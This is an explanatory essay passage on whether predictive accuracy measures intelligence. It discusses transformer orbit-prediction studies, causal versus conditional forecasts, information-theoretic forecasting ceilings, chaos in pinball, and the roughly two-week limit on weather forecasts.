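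Scientists want more than accurate predictions. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) also describes an oracle whose predictions are always right, and says that scientists would not be satisfied with it. Its test of understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who call a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who understands gravity can tell that a planet will speed up as it falls towards the sun, without calculating its speed.

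### A model that predicted orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an accurate predictor had picked up an explanation along the way. They chose planetary orbits because astronomers could predict these before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law under which the force between the sun and a planet is proportional to

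(mass of the sun × mass of the planet) ÷ (distance between them)².

The experiment went as follows.

1. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, each with up to ten planets, and recorded where the planets were at regular intervals.
2. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each record.
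3. They tested it on solar systems it had not seen.
4. They trained it further on some examples of the force on a planet, and had it predict the force in other cases.
5. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces.

The orbit forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. One step ahead, their average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if the model had just repeated each planet's last position.

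However, when Vafa and colleagues ran the formula search on the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, but not on distance. They then gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts each force from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times.

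That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and so could hardly be inferred from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues included two correct force values from each test system in the extra training. Only the distance changes within a system, so a model that had learned the inverse-square rule could have calculated the other forces.

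Something similar happened with the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games nearly always chose a legal next move. But when one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one, so it had learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence of a gap between predicting and explaining. The researchers trained a transformer to represent Newton's force. They gave it exact coordinates instead of sorting positions into thousands of bins, and added noise during training so it learned to recover from small errors. They also let it see only the two latest positions, which are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's law. They could then read the force off the network's internal activity almost perfectly.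 When they let it see 100 positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse instead, and the force only roughly. This second network, which used an ellipse as Kepler did, made more accurate forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Kepler's method can therefore get a higher forecasting score than Newton's on ordinary orbits. Anyone who thinks Newton understood more has to explain what the score doesn't measure.

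A test of prediction can miss a lack of understanding if it includes too few kinds of question. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would fly off and never come back. Someone who only fits ellipses to past positions would go on predicting the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a forecaster needs the mechanism to handle cases unlike any it has seen. Vafa and colleagues have some evidence for this from Othello, where the models that tracked the board better also did better at new tasks, such as identifying which colour had more pieces. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, although only a handful of models took part. So testing accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question detects much of what people mean by understanding.

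This answer doesn't work for Deutsch's oracle, which correctly predicts the result of every experiment, however unfamiliar. Its weakness is that it can't decide which experiments are worth asking about.

### Choosing well

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is the ability to predict, they are equally intelligent. Chen thinks this definition leaves something out, and proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, treat biological intelligence as accurate prediction, but they also give action a role, describing intelligent behaviour as a way of controlling one's situation by reducing uncertainty.

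The umbrella is not a very good test, because whether the man without one has benefited depends on what he wants, and he may enjoy the rain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this dependence on goals as the main difference between prediction and "steering", which means bringing about the outcomes one wants. Excellent forecasters with the same information will tend to agree, whereas generals on opposite sides of a war will work for opposite results however skilled they are. Prediction also involves some choice of goals, since the ranking of Ben and Dev depended on the scoring rule, but the goals of two generals can differ far more than scoring rules do.

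Arbital deals with this by judging each agent by its own goals. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program meets this standard for most people. If one of its moves looks odd to you, you should conclude that the move is better than it looks, because you won't find a better one by studying the board.

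A reasoner can have epistemic efficiency without being equally good at choosing plans. A stock market's short-term share prices are very hard to out-predict, but the market doesn't choose between plans. Nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that no person could suggest a better design.

To choose well whether to do something, a person also needs to predict what would happen if she did it, which may differ from what usually happens when people do it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a voter who wonders whether a victory for the Democrats would hurt the economy. Suppose the chances are as follows.

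| | Economy bad at the election | Economy good at the election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the Democrats win | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins | 70% | 20% |

Before the election, an accurate forecaster will give a 60% chance of a bad economy next year if the Democrats win and 30% if they lose. The forecasts differ because voters are reacting to economic trouble that has already started, not because the election result affects the economy. A voter who used these forecasts to decide how to vote would be making a mistake, even though the forecasts are accurate.

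The 60% and 30% are conditional forecasts, while the voter needs a causal one. Alexander explains that a forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones. In this example, the forecaster only needs to hold the economy at the time of the election fixed. The chance is then 70% or 20%, depending on the economy, whoever wins. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to consider but manageable for an AI. The method still requires someone to list the factors that matter, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

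Some evidence suggests that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't automatically carry over to conditional questions. Alexander writes that by November 2026, AI forecasters were equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse. They seemed not to fully understand such questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. This is a second-hand report without figures, and the models tested are now a year out of date. The institute is preparing a better test. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already asks AI models how the risk of various catastrophes would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

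Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can observe the alternative, such as what the losing party in an election would have done in office. The institute's researchers avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on as many times as they like. We don't yet know how well skill at *Freeciv* predicts skill at economic policy.

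A defender of the predictive standard can accept all this and say that the test should include causal questions. This reply mostly works for chess. A player usually has a few dozen legal moves, and if she could accurately predict her chance of winning after each, she would only have to pick the move with the highest chance. The spaceship engineers have no list of designs to choose from, so they have to think of some before they can predict how each would turn out.

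### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would rather drop the word "intelligence". They say that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI.

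This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to know how AI will affect the world. Power can even make prediction unnecessary, since someone who controls the heating has little need to forecast the room's temperature. But power is a poor measure of how well someone reasons. A foolish king has far more of it than a brilliant mathematician in prison. Narayanan and Kapoor also need predictive accuracy for their own argument. Their claim that people already forecast elections about as well as anyone could is about accuracy, and no measure of power could test it.

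### Learning quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from what it has met before. He considers skill only the output of intelligence, because enough training can make a system very good at one task even if it can do nothing else. He doesn't present his definition as the only correct one.

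Suppose two newcomers arrive in a place where rain follows a fixed pattern. Each forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day until he works out the pattern, then forecasts every day correctly with full certainty. One takes 10 days to work it out and the other takes 100. If the test starts on day 101, both get perfect scores, which don't show how fast each one learned, the thing Chollet cares about. If it starts on the day they arrive, their total Brier penalties are 2.5 and 25. So a forecasting score can measure how fast people learn, as long as the test starts when the subject is new to all of them and they begin with the same knowledge.

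It is less clear that learning speed should replace accuracy. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a friendly dialogue about Chollet's view, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. If the fast learner had arrived only yesterday, a farmer in the fifth month would do better to ask the slow one. Learning speed is also hard to measure. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

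### Finding proofs and inventions

In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, so their forecast got a Brier score of about 0.90, where lower is better. A forecast of 95% would have scored 0.0025. But a more accurate forecast would not have helped anyone find the proof, which is an ability that forecasting scores don't measure.

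Mathematicians already have something like Deutsch's oracle for proofs. The proof checker Coq checks whether a text is a valid proof, but mathematicians still have to work out what to write. With 50 symbols to choose from, the number of possible texts 1,000 symbols long has about 1,700 digits.

Still, we could find proofs through prediction if a reasoner could reliably answer a different kind of question, such as "Is there a valid proof of this theorem, 1,000 symbols long, that begins with A?" We could go through the alphabet until the answer was yes, then do the same for the second symbol, and so on. The whole proof would take at most 50,000 questions. Even a reasoner who picked the right next symbol only 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in about 37% of attempts, and Coq would catch the failures.

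In principle, a reasoner whose predictions were accurate on enough kinds of question could also find proofs. But nobody asks forecasters the questions this would require, and a reasoner who could answer them would already be a great mathematician. Inventions are harder to reduce to prediction questions, because inventors often have to think of the purpose as well as the design.

### Do any of these objections bring back certainty?

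Predictive accuracy is not the whole of intelligence, because a reasoner also needs to choose and to discover. A mind that answered every forecasting question put to it, but never thought of a plan, an experiment or a proof to try, would lack an ability that ordinary engineers have. The other objections only affect how we should measure accuracy. The satellite example shows that we should compare forecasters who had the same opportunities to observe, and differences in learning speed show that we should start scoring them early. Vafa and colleagues' result shows that accuracy on one kind of question is not enough, but it doesn't rule out accuracy across many kinds as a standard.

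None of this makes certain knowledge the better standard. An engineer can understand her spaceship very well without being certain that it will fly, and a chess program can beat anyone without knowing how its opponent will reply. Someone who learns quickly draws conclusions from less evidence than a slow learner, so he has less reason to be certain of them. A proof does bring something close to certainty, but people who could never have found the proof can become just as certain by checking it.

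Deutsch's argument is even stronger against certainty than against accuracy. His oracle is never wrong about any experiment, much like Laplace's intellect, yet he thinks it could not design a spaceship. He recalls hoping as a child that a person could still know everything that was known, but he meant understanding it, and he hated memorising facts. Accuracy is still the right way to compare forecasters on questions that require no invention, such as how much rain will fall next month.

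## What sets a limit that no forecaster can pass?

Ben's forecast is wrong on 12 days in 100, even though he learns everything he can from the clouds. A superintelligence that saw only those clouds would do no better on average. To beat Ben, a forecaster has to see something he doesn't. Information theory provides a way to calculate exactly how much an observation can help.

### The lowest possible penalty

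The entropy of an outcome measures how uncertain it is to someone who knows only the base rate, meaning how often the outcome usually happens. If it rains on a fraction p of days, the entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is also the expected logarithmic penalty for forecasting p every day. If it rains on 30 days in 100, the penalty is 0.611, which was Anna's score.

Observations usually lower the entropy. On the 30 days when Ben sees threatening clouds, the chance of rain is 80% and the entropy is 0.500. On the other 70 days, the chance is about 9% and the entropy is 0.293. The average over all 100 days, 0.355, is the conditional entropy of rain given the clouds, which was also Ben's score.

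Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, sets out the general result. For any forecasting method,

expected logarithmic penalty = conditional entropy + avoidable error.

If a forecaster says r when the right probability given her information is p, her avoidable error is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The avoidable error is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Someone who sees Ben's clouds and says 90% instead of 80% incurs an average extra penalty of 0.044 on those days. Because the avoidable error is never negative, nobody with the same information can expect a penalty below the conditional entropy, which is the forecasting ceiling under the logarithmic score.

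No forecaster can gain more over the base rate than the entropy minus the conditional entropy, a difference information theorists call the mutual information. For clouds and rain it is 0.611 − 0.355, or 0.256. This limit holds for every possible method. Catt credits the result to the climate scientist Timothy DelSole.

The equality holds only for the logarithmic score, but mutual information limits the Brier score too. By a standard inequality, a forecaster's resolution can't exceed half the mutual information. Ben's resolution is 0.107, which is below the limit of 0.128 (half of 0.256). So if an observation carries almost no information about the outcome, no forecaster can use it to do much better than Anna on either score.

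### How often must a forecaster be wrong?

An inequality named after the information theorist Robert Fano turns the entropy ceiling into a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose a forecaster has to name one of M possible outcomes, and she is wrong a fraction e of the time. Then

conditional entropy ≤ −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln(M − 1).

To see why, suppose someone hears the forecaster's prediction and is then told whether it was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other M − 1 outcomes happened. That person now knows the outcome, so the two messages must have removed all the uncertainty that remained after the prediction. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty they can remove.

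For rain, M is 2, so the last term is zero. The conditional entropy given the clouds is 0.355, so e must be at least 0.114. Anyone who sees only what Ben sees should therefore expect to get at least about 11 days in 100 wrong, and Ben gets 12 wrong.

With more outcomes, the bound can be much lower than the error rate a forecaster can achieve. Suppose eight horses have equal chances of winning a race, which gives an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08, and a form guide reduces this to 1.39. By Fano's inequality, a reader of the guide will pick the wrong horse at least 37% of the time. She can reach 37% only if the guide leaves one horse with a 63% chance and the other seven with about 5% each. If the guide instead narrows the field to four horses with equal chances, the entropy is also 1.39, but she will be wrong 75% of the time.

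### New observations move the ceiling

The conditional entropy of rain is 0.355 given the clouds Ben sees, but only 0.251 given the dull forecaster's satellite photographs. Ben could not have reached 0.251 however much he thought about the clouds.

Thinking can't raise this limit because any analysis of the clouds is a function of the clouds, so it can't contain more information about tomorrow's weather than they do. It can contain less, since a forecaster who reduces the whole sky to "cloudy" or "clear" may throw away detail that mattered. In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), Catt explains that forecasters can improve a forecast only by getting better information or making better use of the information they already have. A more complicated model can do only the second.

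The ceiling also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Catt considers a series in which each day's value is a fraction φ of the previous day's, plus a random bell-curve shock. For someone who knows today's value, the most that can be gained over the base rate at h days ahead is −½ ln(1 − φ^(2h)). If φ is 0.3, this comes to 0.047 for tomorrow and 0.004 for the day after. If φ is 0.95, it comes to 1.16 for tomorrow, 0.22 at ten days and 0.02 at thirty. (Catt's text gives larger gains for ten and thirty days, but they don't follow from the formula.)

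Looking further ahead doesn't always make prediction harder. In Catt's seasonal example, each month's value depends on the previous month and on the same month a year earlier. Knowing this month's value is worth about 0.14 for predicting next month, almost nothing for six months ahead, and about 0.5 for twelve, so someone who gave up after failing at six months would miss the best forecasts.

Nobody knows the true conditional entropy of anything as complicated as an economy, and forecasting records give only one-sided evidence about it. If a forecaster beats the base rate by 0.2 over many questions, the mutual information must be about 0.2 or more. If nobody beats the base rate, the data may contain nothing useful, or everybody's methods may be poor. Catt proposes estimating the mutual information from past data before building any model. That would help, but the statistical method used for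 the estimate can also miss patterns, as forecasters can.

### How chaos shortens forecasts

Even a forecaster with excellent observations may find that they soon stop being useful. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the usual form,

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size, solving for t gives

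horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error).

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of one metre. The table compares a chaotic system, in which errors double every day, with one in which the error grows each day by only the size of the initial error.

| Initial error | Horizon with doubling | Horizon with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 10 days | about 3 years |
| 1 micrometre | 20 days | about 2,700 years |
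| 1 nanometre | 30 days | about 2.7 million years |

If errors grew by the same amount each day, an instrument a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast horizon a thousandfold. In the chaotic system it adds ten days, and adding ten more takes another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson write in a note that better measurement brings only logarithmic returns.

This also explains how chaos lowers the entropy ceiling. *Hypersensitivity to perturbation* describes Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy as the rate at which a forecaster must supply initial data to keep predicting a chaotic system. If errors double every day, each further day of forecast uses up another binary digit of the original measurement. Once the digits run out, the measurement has almost no mutual information with the details of the future.

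The horizon formula is only approximate because λ is an average. In the encyclopedia's example, an error grows by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. It ends up 32 times larger, which averages to a doubling per step, even though it shrank on the third. A forecaster who knows when errors shrink can tell which forecasts to trust. The encyclopedia calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, and mentions how useful the evening weather forecast is. The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, and the two-week limit on weather forecasts depends partly on whether that assumption is true.

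### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts works through an example in which the limit comes surprisingly soon. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks on a flat table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The example tracks how errors grow by comparing two balls that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance d apart.

1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is at least d/R, measured in radians.
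2. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have travelled the 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. Here is what happens to an initial error about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 62 nanometres |
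| 8 | 39 micrometres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces the error has grown about 244 million times and is larger than the radius of a disk. If one ball hit the next disk in the centre, the other would miss it.

AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence, however good its simulation and equipment, could predict a pinball's path for more than 12 bounces. It bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and it takes the width of an atom as the finest precision anyone could achieve. That is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Correcting this hardly changes the conclusion, because the extra precision adds only ten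 bounces. The atoms in the real disks it bounces off also jiggle, so the practical limit may well be close to 12.

Even a low limit on prediction can be far above current performance. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, while a machine with atomic precision could predict about twelve. Neither could predict where the ball will be after a hundred bounces, but the machine could predict where it will be after six almost perfectly, while the player would be guessing.

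### Which sources of uncertainty are permanent?

A forecast can fail for several reasons, and some of them are much easier to do something about than others.

| Source of uncertainty | What could reduce it | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum chance | Nothing, on the orthodox reading | Yes, though it is often too small to matter |
| Finite measurement | Better instruments | Some error always remains, but it can get smaller |
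| Limits of computation | Faster machines, better methods | For some problems |
| Missing data | More observations | Mostly not |
| Poor models | Research | No |

Quantum chance would limit forecasters even if a deterministic pilot-wave theory were true, because no one could use the theory to make more accurate predictions. This chance may or may not affect large objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photon that strikes a chaotic pendulum. In principle, the pendulum's motion could magnify the push until it changed the whole swing. But friction might damp the effect first, or the photon might arrive when small differences are shrinking.

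Perfect measurement is impossible because it would need infinitely many digits, more than the universe could store, and because the instrument would disturb what it was measuring. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) also argues that anyone who could track every molecule of a gas could sort the fast ones from the slow ones and so break the second law of thermodynamics, which a superintelligence presumably can't do. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the usual answer in physics is that whoever does the sorting has to spend energy on erasing old records. The second law therefore makes tracking molecules require energy but doesn't forbid it. With so many molecules, the energy needed would be enormous.

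The entropy ceiling doesn't account for limits of computation. The conditional entropy of a distant digit of pi is zero, but someone who can only assign each possible digit a probability of 1/10 still receives a penalty of 2.30. Real forecasters can fall short of the ceiling because they lack time to think, even when they have all the information they need.

Models improve with research, but not always steadily. According to the encyclopedia, a more realistic model of a linear system reliably gives better predictions, but a small step towards realism can make predictions of a nonlinear system worse. A few years without progress are therefore weak evidence that forecasters have reached a limit.

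One forecaster can also remove uncertainty that another can't. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong version of the AI Impacts essay, gives the example of a coin toss. A person watching the toss can't predict the result with better than 50% accuracy, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to see how the coin will land.

### Does chaos put a low ceiling on skill?

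Heninger and Johnson draw a conclusion about skill as well as about prediction. Their argument goes roughly like this.

1. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains at the start.
3. So no mind can reliably predict the details of such a system beyond a certain horizon.
4. A mind can't base its plans on things it can't predict.
5. So extra intelligence soon stops adding much skill at tasks that depend on those details.

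AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the conclusion with three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, and programs have been better than people at it since 1997. But nobody can plan a shot in pinball if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. A machine could beat people at pinball only by reacting faster or by steering the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

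The first three steps are sound for systems that really are chaotic, but they apply only to details. Heninger and Johnson say themselves that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, and that a superintelligence might be better at this. A standard example is the rule

new value = 4 × old value × (1 − old value),

which keeps a number between 0 and 1 moving around chaotically. Errors double at each step on average, so a starting error of one in a million ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. Yet from almost any starting value, the number spends a third of its time below 0.25. A forecaster who says "one third" for a distant step will be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as anyone can be.

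Heninger and Johnson also describe systems whose statistics are hard to predict. Sometimes the statistics change chaotically, and sometimes they depend on exactly how the system starts. Even then, a few patterns may survive, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, but could not recover most of the information that chaos has destroyed.

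Critics mostly attack the fourth step, which would rule out human planning too. AI Impacts considers this objection in its pinball essay and explains that professionals excel by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it carefully at a ramp that scores well and sends it back to them. They score most of their points in the parts of the board where the ball moves predictably.

That explains human success well, but it undermines the claim about skill. The commenter on the LessWrong version asks what would have changed if the limit had been 13 bounces, or 1,200. The essay doesn't connect the number of bounces to a score. According to another remark quoted on the thread, the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. The commenter also mentions Go, which a program can play far better than any human without being able to tell for certain who will win a game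 between two professionals. Heninger and Johnson have shown a limit on forecasting where the ball goes, but they haven't shown a low limit on how well pinball can be played.

A second objection is that humans may still have plenty of regularity to find. AI Impacts gives earthquakes as an example of something that is hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but errors in predicting it probably take more than 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so chaos sets no limit on any earthquake forecast that people would care about. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault, and better instruments might supply that data. AI Impacts also warns that it is difficult to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic.

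The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with distant goals, where detailed prediction is impossible. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities more, such as charisma. Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their data only compare people with other people, so they are very weak evidence about how much a far more intelligent mind could achieve.

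### Steering in place of prediction

The third objection is that a mind that can steer an unstable system may not need to predict it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on early weather forecasting, reportedly said, "What we cannot predict, we shall control."

Suppose a pinball player can measure the ball's position only to within a tenth of a millimetre, but can nudge it after every bounce. By the next bounce the error has grown to half a millimetre, still small compared with a 2 cm disk. She measures again, nudges the ball back on course, and can repeat this for as long as she likes. Without the nudges, she would lose track of the ball after about three bounces.

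The commenter argues that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone. The systems that hold it in place aren't very clever, but they react fast enough to correct each disturbance while it is small.

Kapitza's pendulum stays upright without anyone measuring it or knowing which way it is about to fall. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest touch, but if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it stays upright and swings back after a small push. For a weight on a light rod 20 cm long, moving the pivot 1 cm either side of its middle position about 32 times a second is enough.

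A tiny push can have huge effects on a chaotic system, but this makes the system easier to steer only for someone who can predict what the push will do. Moving a pinball by the width of an atom could decide where it goes twelve bounces later, but a player would need to know its position even more precisely than that to choose the right direction. Frequent corrections avoid the problem because each one requires a forecast of only a single bounce.

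AI Impacts accepts that people can control some chaotic systems, but only by intervening continually. The controller has to act on the same kind of disturbance that the system magnifies, before it grows too large. Controlling the weather, for example, would require daily adjustments. Controlling a brain could be far harder, because AI Impacts estimates that chaotic errors in networks of neurons grow on a timescale of less than a second. If the brain magnifies the random motion of single molecules, a controller would also need to make atomic-scale corrections inside someone's head. But if those motions average out at some larger scale, as they do in many systems, cruder signals from outside might be enough.

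This answer is right that steering requires continued intervention, which rules out schemes in which a superintelligence makes one subtle move and then waits months for a precise result. It doesn't restore the low limit on skill, since many controllers can keep intervening, as a thermostat does all winter. But steering doesn't help forecasters who can only watch, including most people who forecast next month's rain. Their limit depends on how fast errors grow in the atmosphere and how small the initial errors can be made.

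## Does the weather have a permanent forecasting limit?

The commonly cited limit for forecasting a particular day's weather is about two weeks ahead. If that limit is permanent, even a superintelligence could forecast only a few days further ahead than today's forecasters. The figure began as a rough extrapolation that better instruments could have overturned, and the argument for a permanent limit came later.

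### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer simulation of the global atmosphere, errors doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and extrapolating from this growth gave a limit of roughly two weeks.

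If errors of every size doubled every five days, two weeks would not be a permanent limit, because each halving of the initial error would add five days to the forecast.

Many people credit Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, with discovering the limit. Lorenz (1963) described chaos in a simple system of equations in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*. However, Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that this system has no fixed forecasting limit. A forecaster could predict the system as far ahead as she liked by making the initial error small enough.

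### Why smaller errors may not help

Lorenz made a much stronger claim in 1969. He proposed that in some fluids with many scales of motion, two nearly identical states become as different as two chosen at random within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

The reason is that small motions in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in a single cloud double sooner, and errors in the small eddies around it sooner still. Because all these motions affect one another, an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and eventually to the storm.

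Palmer illustrates this with simple arithmetic. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model with perfect observations gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are in smaller details and grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only 3.5 days, and the next halving adds 1.75.

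| Times the boxes are halved | Horizon if errors of every size grow equally fast | Horizon if each halving doubles the speed of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 14 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 21 days | 12.3 days |
| 3 | 28 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 77 days | 13.99 days |

When small errors grow faster than large ones, the forecast horizon never reaches 14 days, however small the boxes are. Only a forecaster with no initial error could forecast further ahead.

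Palmer chose the doubling for convenience. Whether the horizon is really finite depends on how the wind's energy divides between large and small swirls. An error in a swirl grows in roughly the time the swirl takes to turn, which is its size divided by its wind speed. Suppose the energy at wavenumber k, the number of swirls that fit into a given distance, is proportional to k^−p. Then the turning time is proportional to

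k^((p − 3)/2).

In three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, so a swirl half the size turns in 63% of the time. The horizon is then 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or about 2.7, times the original one. If p is 3 or more, small swirls turn no faster than large ones and the horizon has no upper limit.

This matters because the atmosphere has p close to 3 for large weather systems and closer to 5/3 for small ones. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, say the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a 5/3 spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many swirls can make the large-scale motion more predictable. Lorenz's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a finite limit, but only measurement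 or realistic simulation can show how long it is.

When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have such a limit. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) found evidence for it in simulations and operational forecasts, but only for disturbances much larger than the scales at which viscosity smooths out the air's motion. In *Butterfly effects*, published in Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng conclude that a real butterfly in Brazil could not cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules would damp out the flap of its wings. The limit doesn't depend on disturbances that small, though, because nobody can observe every cloud either.

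### What would a tenfold improvement buy?

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated the limit with the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They ran groups of ten simulations from six dates, three in winter and three in summer. The starting states differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty about the atmosphere in half of the groups, and by a tenth as much in the rest. Every run used the same model, so only the differences in starting states could make the runs diverge.

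With realistic uncertainty in the starting state, the runs in a group became as different from one another as random weather after 10 to 12 days. Cutting that uncertainty to a tenth delayed this to 14 to 15 days, a gain of three to five days. If errors of every size had doubled every five days, as in the 1966 simulation, the gain would have been almost 17 days.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the results with the equation

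growth of error per day = (a × error + b) × (1 − error),

where an error of 1 means that the forecast is no better than random weather. The number a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b represents the errors that spread up from clouds and other small features. If b were zero, a sufficiently tiny initial error would stay tiny for as long as anyone liked. Because b is positive, even a perfect start soon picks up an error. Zhang and colleagues calculated that reducing the starting error to one part in ten billion would extend the forecast by only hours or even minutes beyond what the tenfold cut achieves.

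In one case, northern Europe had a severe cold spell 15 days into the forecast period, while temperatures over most of the United States were near normal. A simulation from the best available starting state missed the cold spell. A second simulation, whose starting state differed from the first simulation's by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, produced slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

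Forecasts of small weather systems reach their limit much sooner. Even with the improved starting conditions, forecasts lost all skill within three days for features under 200 km across, and within ten days for those under 1,000 km.

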